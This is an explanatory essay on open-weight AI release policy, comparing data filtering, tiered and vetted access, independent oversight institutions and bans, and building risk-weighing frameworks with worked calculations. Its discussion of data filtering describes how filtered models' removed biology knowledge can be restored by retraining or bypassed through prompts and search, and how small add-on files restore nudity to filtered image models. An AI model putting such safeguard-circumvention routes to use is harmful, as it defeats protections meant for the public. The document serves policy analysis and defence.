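A model that never learned how to make a pathogen can't be talked into explaining it. Developers can try to produce such a model by filtering the text it learns from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, in two stages:

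1. A program searches every document for words that suggest dangerous biology.
2. A small language model reads the documents that contain them and judges which really cover the subject. The developer leaves those out.

The second stage is necessary because a list of words alone would also remove a lot of ordinary medicine.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons without making them worse at unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose protection was added after their initial training.

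Unlearning is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model, but Petropoulos and colleagues report criticism that it either damages useful abilities or is too easy to undo. If a subject was instead filtered out of the training data, an attacker has to teach it to the model almost from scratch.

That attack was fairly cheap, though. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so the largest version of it needed about

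6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations.

A single Nvidia H100 chip can do this in around nine hours. The experiment is good evidence of resistance to an amateur, but little evidence of resistance to a state weapons programme with thousands of chips. An attacker may not need to retrain the model, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Someone who already has the right scientific papers, or connects the model to a search engine, can bypass much of the protection. The ineffective attempt with gpt-oss suggests that results may also differ in larger models.

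Filtering has done less against hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. Removing the material therefore cancelled

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33) = 17%

of the improvement. Moonshot published a model that was much better at hacking than the last one, only less so than it could have been.

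This is probably because so much of hacking is ordinary programming, which customers pay for. A model can also learn the skill through practice. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training, in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of building exploits, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, a larger rise than Z.ai had intended. Filtering the base model's training text would probably have done little to prevent that.

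Filtering training data also does little to reduce harm to individuals. Romance scams require no rare knowledge that filtering could remove. A developer can leave nude pictures out of an image model's training data, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, but users can easily find such pictures and use them to train a small add-on file that lets the model generate nudity.

Filtering has a large advantage over vetted access because everybody still gets the weights. The developer may keep an unfiltered version, and defenders lose the same knowledge as attackers, but a hospital or university can run the model without anyone's permission. For biological weapons, filtering is the best candidate for lowering the risk of catastrophe without concentrating power.

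### Openness according to tested danger

A developer could choose the type of release to suit each model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

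The thresholds don't exist yet. Özcan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models from May 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous in areas such as biological weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the danger Anthropic was worried about, so R1 may still have been safer. Nobody could tell without a shared test, and each company followed its own rules. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from. In countries that could enforce the law, this would at least stop careless developers from exempting themselves.

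Restricted downloads have a more basic weakness, because every approved researcher holds a copy that could leak. Suppose 200 research groups each have a 1% chance of losing the weights in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%.

The 1% figure is hypothetical, but this kind of leak has happened. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them on 4chan. A leak from the UK Biobank would harm the people whose data it holds, whereas any attacker could use a leaked model. Sandboxes avoid this risk, but whoever runs the sandbox can shut a researcher out.

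Tiered release would probably do little to protect victims of fraud and deepfakes, because the models used to harm them are mostly not the most capable ones. A Stable Diffusion model from 2022, for example, would pass any safety test that screens for biological or hacking ability.

Tiered release also closes off the models that matter most for the balance of power. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Citizens would then have the weights of only weak models, while a few companies kept the strong ones. Tiered release can lower catastrophic misuse and preserve most of the everyday benefits of openness, but it sacrifices openness as a check on the most powerful AI.

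### Independent institutions with access to closed models

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Asawa and Gonzalez argue that the debate rests on a false choice. They describe one camp that wants to restrict powerful models and another that sees safety warnings as an excuse to restrict competition. They think both camps have legitimate fears, but that each has accepted one bad outcome to avoid the other.

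Asawa and Gonzalez want new non-profit institutions at the frontier of AI, with enough money, computing power and talent to compete with the companies. These institutions would study the most capable models from the inside, train researchers and advise governments. Outside testers already get some access, but the companies decide who gets it, what testers may examine, how much they may publish and when their access ends. Asawa and Gonzalez would take those decisions away from the companies. They compare this with medicine, where a company develops a drug but doesn't approve it by itself. Andy Konwinski, who proposed a similar research commons, commented on their draft, so the two proposals are not entirely independent.

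The charge is fair for research and supervision. Independent scientists can check a model for a secret loyalty, or measure how much it helps with biological weapons, without it being released on the internet. An institution with secure access could do this better than most people with a downloaded copy, because it could examine the best closed models. Fewer people would also have the weights than if they were published, though each institution that held them would be another target for theft.

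But open weights have benefits that such an institution can't provide. They let a hospital keep using its model even if a provider or government withdraws access to closed ones, and they let an activist use a model without sending her plans to a company. Understanding a dangerous model also doesn't give the institution the power to stop the company that owns it. The institution could warn the public and the courts, which might be enough against an ordinary abuse but not against an attempt to seize power already under way.

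The institutions would also have to stay independent. Asawa and Gonzalez observe that the frontier companies started with much the same mission, then adopted for-profit structures because the research was so expensive. They hope that permanent support from governments, industry and philanthropists would keep this from happening again. But an institution might hesitate to criticise a government it relied on, or AI companies it relied on for money and chips.

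There are more than two release policies, but for any particular model, someone still has to choose between publishing the weights and withholding them.

### What a ban would involve

*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models in July 2026. Most of the AI industry objected in a letter organised by Nvidia. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, which left Anthropic as the only major company that hadn't signed. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

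*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what form a ban would take, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. The answers depend largely on whom the law applies to.

A US ban on publishing weights could stop American developers such as Amazon and Nvidia, but not Chinese ones such as Moonshot and Z.ai. The best Chinese open models are ahead of the best American ones, so an attacker could still download the same model as before.

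A ban on hosting would apply to websites that distribute models and cloud companies that run them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, most obviously large hosting companies. A ban would hinder an amateur who can't afford the hardware for a large model, but a foreign state or a rich criminal gang could use its own machines.

A ban on *use* would apply to everyone with a copy. To enforce it, the police would have to search private computers, and the people they most wanted to stop would be the least likely to comply. Hospitals and businesses would comply and become more dependent on closed providers. Foreign governments that joined the ban would lose their protection against another shutdown like the one in June.

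In the United States, a ban could also conflict with the right to free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. American courts very rarely let a government require permission to publish speech, and when they do, they generally insist on quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. These protections would make it harder for the government to block a dangerous model, but also harder for a president to grant licences only to friendly companies.

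Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes a ban on Chinese models for economic reasons. It argues that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares them to the steep American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices. If a ban prevented a pandemic, it would be worth the higher prices. A more serious objection is that a ban in one country would stop many harmless users but few determined attackers.

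### The options against the three risks

Each entry compares an option to publishing the full model's weights at once. Entries marked E rest mainly on evidence, and those marked A rest mainly on argument.

| Option | Harm to individuals | Catastrophic misuse | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Slightly lower (A) | Lower until open models catch up (E) | Higher (E) |
| Two-week delay | No change (A) | Barely lower (A) | No change (E) |
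| Filtered training data | Little change (A) | Lower for biology, slightly lower for hacking (E) | Little change (A) |
| Tiers by tested danger | Little change (A) | Lower if all leading developers take part (A) | Higher for the strongest models (A) |
| Independent institutions with access to closed models | Slightly lower (A) | Lower (A) | Higher, but less so than with ordinary closed release (A) |
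| Ban on open weights in one country | Slightly lower (A) | Little change (A) | Higher (A) |

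## What would a framework that weighs both risks need?

If vetted access lowers one risk and raises another, a developer deciding whether to use it needs to know how large each change is and how to compare them. Researchers have developed fairly careful ways to estimate the harm that publishing a model might do, but they have paid much less attention to the harm of withholding one.

### Estimating the harm of a release

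Much of the later work builds on the method that Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm would happen without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
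4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, the harm that open models add.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added harm.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Describing the existing risk and defences first keeps the analyst from blaming a model for harm that would have happened anyway. For example, a model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a virus adds little danger, and an AI-written phishing email still has to get past the same spam filters as any other.

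Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies against these steps. The studies covered phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without consent, and child abuse imagery. Six of the seven were incomplete, so they couldn't show by themselves that open models had made things worse. This doesn't mean that their findings were wrong or that the dangers were small.

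Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images, because users could adapt open models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop. Later evidence supports that judgement. They judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, which looks much less convincing after GLM-5.3. But they stated the assumptions behind that judgement, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so a reader in 2026 can see which assumption to check again.

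The first step is also easy to do badly. Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or describe them inconsistently. One developer might test whether a model helps a novice with no laboratory and another whether it helps a trained biologist, yet both might report testing for "biological risk". Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial.

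In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked the broader question of whether society could get the benefits of openness in a less dangerous way. They examined three benefits: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI. For each, they set out the usual argument, considered how well it carries over from ordinary software, and looked for alternatives to open release. For instance, auditors could get special access to a closed model, and the public could have a say in developers' decisions through democratic oversight.

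Seger and colleagues doubted that the good record of open-source software would carry over to highly capable AI. Openness helps ordinary software because outsiders find flaws and defenders fix them. Flaws in a large AI model take more time and money to study, the fixes are often difficult, and nobody can make users install them. Seger and colleagues concluded that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, though society's defences might later improve. They also concluded that governments should enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough.

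The newest framework for open models, which Tse and colleagues published in November 2026, builds that idea into the assessment. It requires developers to consider the most dangerous version of a model that a well-resourced group could produce by retraining it, and to compare that danger with society's ability to withstand it. The same model might therefore be acceptable in a society that screens DNA orders and unacceptable in one that doesn't. Developers can release green-zone models in full, but they stage or restrict the release of yellow-zone models and suspend the release of red-zone models. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so at least one leading open developer has endorsed the principle that some models should stay closed.

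None of these methods provides a way to decide when both choices are dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and that it leaves out what society loses if the developer doesn't publish. Tse and colleagues tell developers to weigh the benefits, including the diffusion of power, but their zones depend on risk alone. They also leave out systemic risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse. That reason is sensible if the only question is whether openness does harm, but defenders of openness claim that it reduces some systemic risks, and an analysis that omits those risks can't count the reduction as a benefit.

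### Estimating the harm of withholding

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, comes closest to filling this gap. His mathematical model compares four policies:

- keeping the model behind controlled access
- giving selected defenders an early copy and publishing the weights later
- publishing the weights at once with safeguards
- publishing them at once with few safeguards

For each policy, he adds up the benefits over time, then subtracts the harm from misuse and a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. For the open policies, the penalty represents the danger that released weights can't be recalled. For controlled access, it represents a break-in at the provider, many services failing together, or "political capture", in which the powerful take control of the system.

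Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with few safeguards in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 25.8% of the combinations where the assumed drawbacks of closed control were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 12.7% of those where they were in the highest. An analyst who leaves these drawbacks out will therefore recommend closed release too often.

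These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey allowed, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of the combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. He calls his inputs illustrative and lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders take to get a comparable model another way. He also uses a single number for the harm from closed control, covering everything from a data breach to a coup, so he has not yet done the hardest part of the estimate.

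### How small risks add up

Marginal risk depends on what an analyst compares a model with. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that developers use very different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or a competitor's. A baseline that moves up after every release hides the growth in total risk. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar warning.

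Suppose ten companies each publish two models a year, and each model adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. After one year, the chance has risen by

20 × 0.01 = 0.2 percentage points,

which is about twice what Greenblatt expects from open models that can help amateurs make biological weapons. Every company could truthfully report that its own releases had added very little.

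Comparing a model with competitors' models can make this worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy under which, if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains why this may be false. A developer can easily misjudge a rival's model. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second poorly safeguarded product adds to the harm from the first. And if several companies have such a policy, one company that releases a model with few safeguards can cause all of them to weaken theirs at the same time.

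*Marginal risk is BS*, a newsletter post, rejects the whole idea of marginal risk. It compares an AI developer to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that an equally careless laboratory nearby wouldn't make this acceptable. It also observes that a developer can make any increase in risk look small by dividing it into smaller steps.

A reader of the post illustrated a related problem with an extreme example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of disaster is

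(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.3%.

With only two developers the risk is 86.4%, and a third raises it by just 2.9 percentage points, to about 89%. Each of the three can make the same calculation about itself, so their marginal risks add up to less than 9 points, far below the risk they have created together.

Marginal risk is still needed to decide about a single model, since withholding one prevents little harm if an equivalent model is already public. But a regulator also has to track total risk in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that the same percentage rise in deaths matters far more for heart attacks than for shark attacks.

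### One definition of harm

A framework that weighs both open and closed release needs one measure that covers fraud, deepfakes, pandemics and coups. Koessler and colleagues suggest expected deaths or economic damage, because a company can then compare different dangers and spend its safety budget consistently.

Deaths are the easiest harm to count, but counting only deaths leaves out most of the harm that openness does to individuals. Few victims of sexual deepfakes die as a result, so their suffering would get almost no weight. A death count would also undervalue political freedom, since a permanent dictatorship might kill fewer people than a pandemic and still be worse. Converting every harm into money doesn't solve this. Greenblatt could value a life at $1 million to $10 million, but there is no accepted price for humiliation or for living under a government that nobody can remove.

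An analyst can make the comparison more transparent by counting deaths, serious non-fatal harm and loss of freedom separately, then stating how much of one would outweigh another. People could then see which weights they disagree with. The analyst also has to apply the same standard to open and closed release. If deaths count when criminals use an open model to attack a hospital, they also count when a hospital loses access to a closed model that its doctors rely on.

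### What would happen under each choice

Commey's method for estimating what a release changes is to ask how long each group would otherwise need to get a comparable model, for example by stealing it or using a rival's. If a group has the same chance of succeeding at every moment, at a rate of *λ* per year, the chance that it still has nothing after *t* years is

e^(−*λt*).

This is also the chance that publishing the model has given the group something it would otherwise lack. In Commey's illustrative figures, *λ* is 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders, who often have fewer ways to get a substitute. After one year, the chance is 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Withholding the model would therefore delay defenders more than well-resourced attackers.

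Publishing may still be the wrong choice. Amateurs may have no other way to get such a model, so a release could give them almost its full benefit. Attackers may also find the model more useful than defenders do.

An analyst has to make the same comparison for power, by asking what rivals, regulators and citizens could do to restrain a company with and without the published model. If another developer would publish an equally good model after the usual capability lag of a few months, one company's decision changes misuse and the concentration of power only for those months.

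### Rare, linked and permanent losses

An average doesn't show how likely the worst outcomes are. In the earlier ten-service example, sharing a model left the expected number of failures unchanged but made it far more likely that all ten would fail together. Regulators in other industries often deal with this by setting two limits, one on individual risk and one on societal risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) explains that in safety regulation, "individual risk" means one person's yearly chance of dying, while "societal risk" means the chance of an event that kills many people.

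For societal risk, the Dutch nuclear rules that Koessler and colleagues describe are deliberately stricter about large accidents. For an accident that kills 10 × *N* people, the highest acceptable yearly chance is

10⁻⁵ / *N*².

| Deaths in one accident | Highest acceptable yearly chance | Expected deaths a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
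| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times less likely. But regulators' limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry.

Copying a rule like this for AI would be difficult. If a nuclear plant is too dangerous, a government can remove the danger by refusing to let anyone build it. If a government stops a developer from publishing a model, there is still a danger from whoever controls the closed version, and that danger might exceed the same limit. When both choices exceed the limit, the analyst has to compare the two dangers directly.

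The comparison should also account for linked dangers. In Commey's model, each group gets a substitute independently, which excludes a single leak that gives everyone the weights at once. Developers use similar technology, so a flaw in a shared safeguard could make many supposedly separate releases dangerous at the same time.

Releasing a model's weights and withholding them can both do permanent damage. Nobody can recall published weights, but a company or government that used a withheld model to seize power might be just as hard to remove. An analyst who counts only the permanence of release will favour withholding too often.

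### One release or a general policy

Estimates for one release can be misleading because small benefits and small risks can both accumulate. One more open model hardly restrains a powerful company, but years of regular publication might support rival developers, independent hosting companies and many people who know how to run models themselves. Benefits and risks may also grow at different rates, so multiplying the effects of one release by a hundred won't necessarily give the effects of a policy of regular open release.

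A regulator could control the total risk by setting one yearly limit for all releases. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, where regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If 20 open models shared a yearly limit of 0.01 percentage points, each could add 0.0005 points on average.

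Somebody would have to divide that allowance among developers, or the first few would use it all. Tse and colleagues instead ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated risk calls for a stricter threshold. Such reviews are easier to introduce but probably less effective, because no single developer controls the total.

### Who bears the harm and who may decide

A favourable total can hide that some people get the benefits and others bear the harm. Women, for example, are the main victims of sexual deepfakes but don't get more of the protection against concentrated power. Some regulators already make allowances for vulnerable groups. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where accidents could affect schools, hospitals or prisons. A framework for AI could set a similarly strict limit on harm to children, whatever the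 total.

Developers can benefit from either restricting or releasing a model. Commey notes that a company selling access profits from restriction even if it protects nobody, and that a company that publishes its model may gain users and weaken a competitor while strangers bear the harm from misuse. Either company could sincerely believe that its business model is also the safest.

Companies can also change their own rules. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes in developers' safety frameworks, reports that one developer changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The developer stated the change openly, and good safeguards might justify it, but a rule that a company can rewrite is a weak constraint. Petropoulos and colleagues similarly object that a developer's own test for releasing open weights rests on "a moving target" and has no outside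 oversight. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) warns that without a clear statement of how much risk is tolerable, the risk may keep rising.

Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limits, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives when the public bears the harm. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt suggests a stricter standard for models that might help amateurs make biological weapons. He thinks a company that published one would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless it had left the decision to an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a well-informed, representative citizens' assembly.

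Government control has a weakness because officials who can pressure a few closed providers have a reason to exaggerate the danger of open models. Decisions about open release should therefore rest with a body independent of both the developers and the head of government, and courts should be able to review them. This process would be slower, but delay matters less for publication than for most decisions because a developer can always publish later.

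### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the comparison works and are not estimates of the real risks. Let

- *C* be the number of people a catastrophe would kill (*C* stood for a probability in the earlier formula for *P*)
- *a* be the yearly chance of catastrophe that openness adds through misuse, called *M* earlier
- *b* be the yearly chance of catastrophe that openness removes by making power less concentrated, called *P* earlier
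- *H* be the number of deaths a year that openness adds through ordinary misuse.

Openness is better if

*b* × *C* > *a* × *C* + *H*.

This simple version counts only deaths, assumes that both kinds of catastrophe would kill the same number of people, and leaves out ordinary benefits such as privacy and research.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, *a* is 0.01%, *b* is 0.02% and *H* is 300. Openness prevents an expected 2,000 deaths a year from concentrated power. It causes an expected 1,000 through catastrophic misuse and another 300 through ordinary misuse, so it saves

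2,000 − 1,000 − 300 = 700 expected lives a year.

If *b* is 0.01% instead, openness prevents only 1,000 deaths and results in a net loss of 300 lives. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time from the first case.

| Change | Expected lives saved by openness each year |
|---|---|
| None | 700 |
| *b* falls from 0.02% to 0.01% | −300 |
| *a* rises from 0.01% to 0.02% | −300 |
| *C* falls from 10 million to 1 million | −200 |
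| *H* rises from 300 to 600 | 400 |

Doubling the deaths from ordinary misuse doesn't change the answer, but a change of one hundredth of a percentage point in either chance of catastrophe does. The two choices are equal when

*b* = *a* + *H* / *C* = 0.01% + 0.003% = 0.013%.

An analyst can recommend openness in this example only if they know that *b* is above 0.013%. Experience can't provide such precision. A yearly chance of 0.02% means one catastrophe in 5,000 years on average, and 0.01% means one in 10,000 years. Even a 10,000-year record would probably be too short to tell them apart, because it would contain about two catastrophes in the first case and one in the second.

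Analysts therefore have to rely on models and expert judgement, which leave a wide range of possible values. Greenblatt's estimate of *a* for biological weapons is slightly above 0.1%. Suppose experts could say only that *a* and *b* were each between 0.001% and 0.1%. The expected effect of openness could then range from 9,600 lives saved a year to 10,200 lost. A single figure from within that range would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever reported it.

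Better methods can narrow the range of estimates a little. Koessler and colleagues describe asking separate experts about each stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the pathogen and releasing it, which also makes it harder for one person to steer the result. They still think risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision. They would use them mainly to help choose capability thresholds, the levels of tested ability that trigger extra safeguards.

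Ziosi and colleagues mention another approach, Robust Decision Making, which planners use for climate risks. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them, rather than one that is best under a single guess. This favours some of the intermediate options. For example, filtering biology out of the training data lowers *a* and hardly affects *b*, so it improves the result of publishing a model whether *b* is large or small. How well such methods suit AI is largely untested.

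### What waiting is worth

Since publication is permanent, a developer who is unsure also has to consider waiting. Suppose there is an 80% chance that releasing a model would save 700 lives, as in the first case above, and a 20% chance that it would cost 5,000. These numbers are also invented. Releasing it now gives an expected result of

0.8 × 700 − 0.2 × 5,000 = −440 lives.

Never releasing it gives zero. Now suppose that the developer can wait and find out which case is true, and that the delay costs 100 lives because people go without the model's protection in the meantime. The developer then releases the model only if it is safe, and the expected result is

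0.8 × 700 − 100 = 460 lives saved.

Waiting is worth 900 lives more than releasing now, although release would probably have turned out well. It can even be the better choice when immediate release saves lives on average. If the chance of the bad case were only 5%, releasing now would save an expected 415 lives and waiting would save 565. In general, waiting avoids an expected loss of 5,000 × *p*, where *p* is the chance of the bad case, at a cost of 100. It is therefore better than releasing now whenever

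*p* > 100 / 5,000 = 2%.

This decision requires much less precision than the previous one, because the developer only has to know whether the chance of a very harmful release is above or below about 2%.

The calculation assumes that waiting reveals whether the model is dangerous, but real tests may not show this. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but detects only some of the dangerous models. In the example with a 20% chance of the bad case, waiting is better than never releasing the model only if the test detects at least 54% of them. If a developer delays and learns nothing, the 100 lives are still lost and the developer faces the same choice as before.

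Waiting may also buy defenders time to prepare. In Commey's model, the chance that they finish before attackers get a substitute and before the weights come out is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)),

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders finish, *λ* is the rate at which attackers get a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the delay in years. With his illustrative rates of 2.5 and 0.95, the chance is 70% for a delay of one year but only 9% for a delay of two weeks. If defenders are slow and attackers fast, even a long delay does little. At rates of 0.5 and 4, a year gives defenders an 11% chance, and a delay without end would hardly improve it.

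Waiting could also lead to many more than 100 deaths. If it led to more than 560 in the example, waiting to find out would be worse than never releasing the model. More seriously, a company or government might use the delay to gain power that it never gives up. Waiting preserves the developer's options only while publishing the weights later would still restrain whoever has the best AI.

### Certain victims and small probabilities

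In the first case of the worked example, openness saves 700 expected lives a year, but about 300 people a year die who would otherwise have lived. The benefit is much less certain than their deaths. Openness would prevent a catastrophe in about two years out of 10,000 and cause one in about one. In each of the other 9,997 years, about 300 people would die because of openness, and it would not affect whether a catastrophe happened.

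Many people would find this wrong even if the arithmetic were correct. The victims didn't agree to the risk, and most would get nothing in return. It seems unfair to tell a victim's family that a tiny change in a probability made up for the death. *Marginal risk is BS* similarly says there are good reasons people don't usually think "on the margin" about harming others. Koessler and colleagues note that limits based on likelihood and severity draw mainly on the principle of utility, which concerns total welfare, while other ways of judging risk give more weight to fairness, rights or consent.

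The best reply is that the victims of a catastrophe would be just as real. Nobody can name them in advance, but nobody can name most of the 300 either. A society that ignored every small chance of disaster would never build flood barriers or stockpile vaccines, and many people would eventually die as a result. Withholding a model can also harm particular people, such as an activist whose government obtains her plans from the provider of the closed service she has to use.

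The difference between contributing to harm by publishing a model and failing to prevent harm by withholding it doesn't clearly favour withholding. In both cases other people do the worst of the harm, whether they are criminals misusing a published model or powerful people misusing a closed one. A developer who can foresee either kind of misuse has some responsibility for it.

The reply is more convincing when the harm is spread widely. Among eight billion people, 300 extra deaths raise the average person's yearly risk of dying by about 0.04 in a million, while the net reduction of 1,000 expected deaths from catastrophes lowers it by about 0.13 in a million. Someone who had no idea whether they would be among the victims could reasonably accept that trade-off.

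But suppose all 300 victims came from a group of 10 million people, such as elderly people in one country whom fraudsters target. Openness would then add 30 in a million to each member's yearly risk and remove only 0.13 in a million. The increase is 30 times the one-in-a-million limit that many regulators set for individual risk. Members of that group would have good reason to refuse, however many lives openness saved elsewhere. They could also object that the harm to them is fairly well established, while the benefit rests on a guess about *b*.

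A framework can take account of this by first limiting the harm to any one group, then comparing totals only for releases within that limit. Compensation would also help victims, except those who have died. The limit would matter most for image models. Publishing a model that makes realistic nude pictures of real people does almost nothing to restrain a powerful company or government, so *b* is close to zero and the release prevents no catastrophe that could offset the harm to victims. Defenders of the release would have to justify that harm by the model's ordinary uses, such as art and design.
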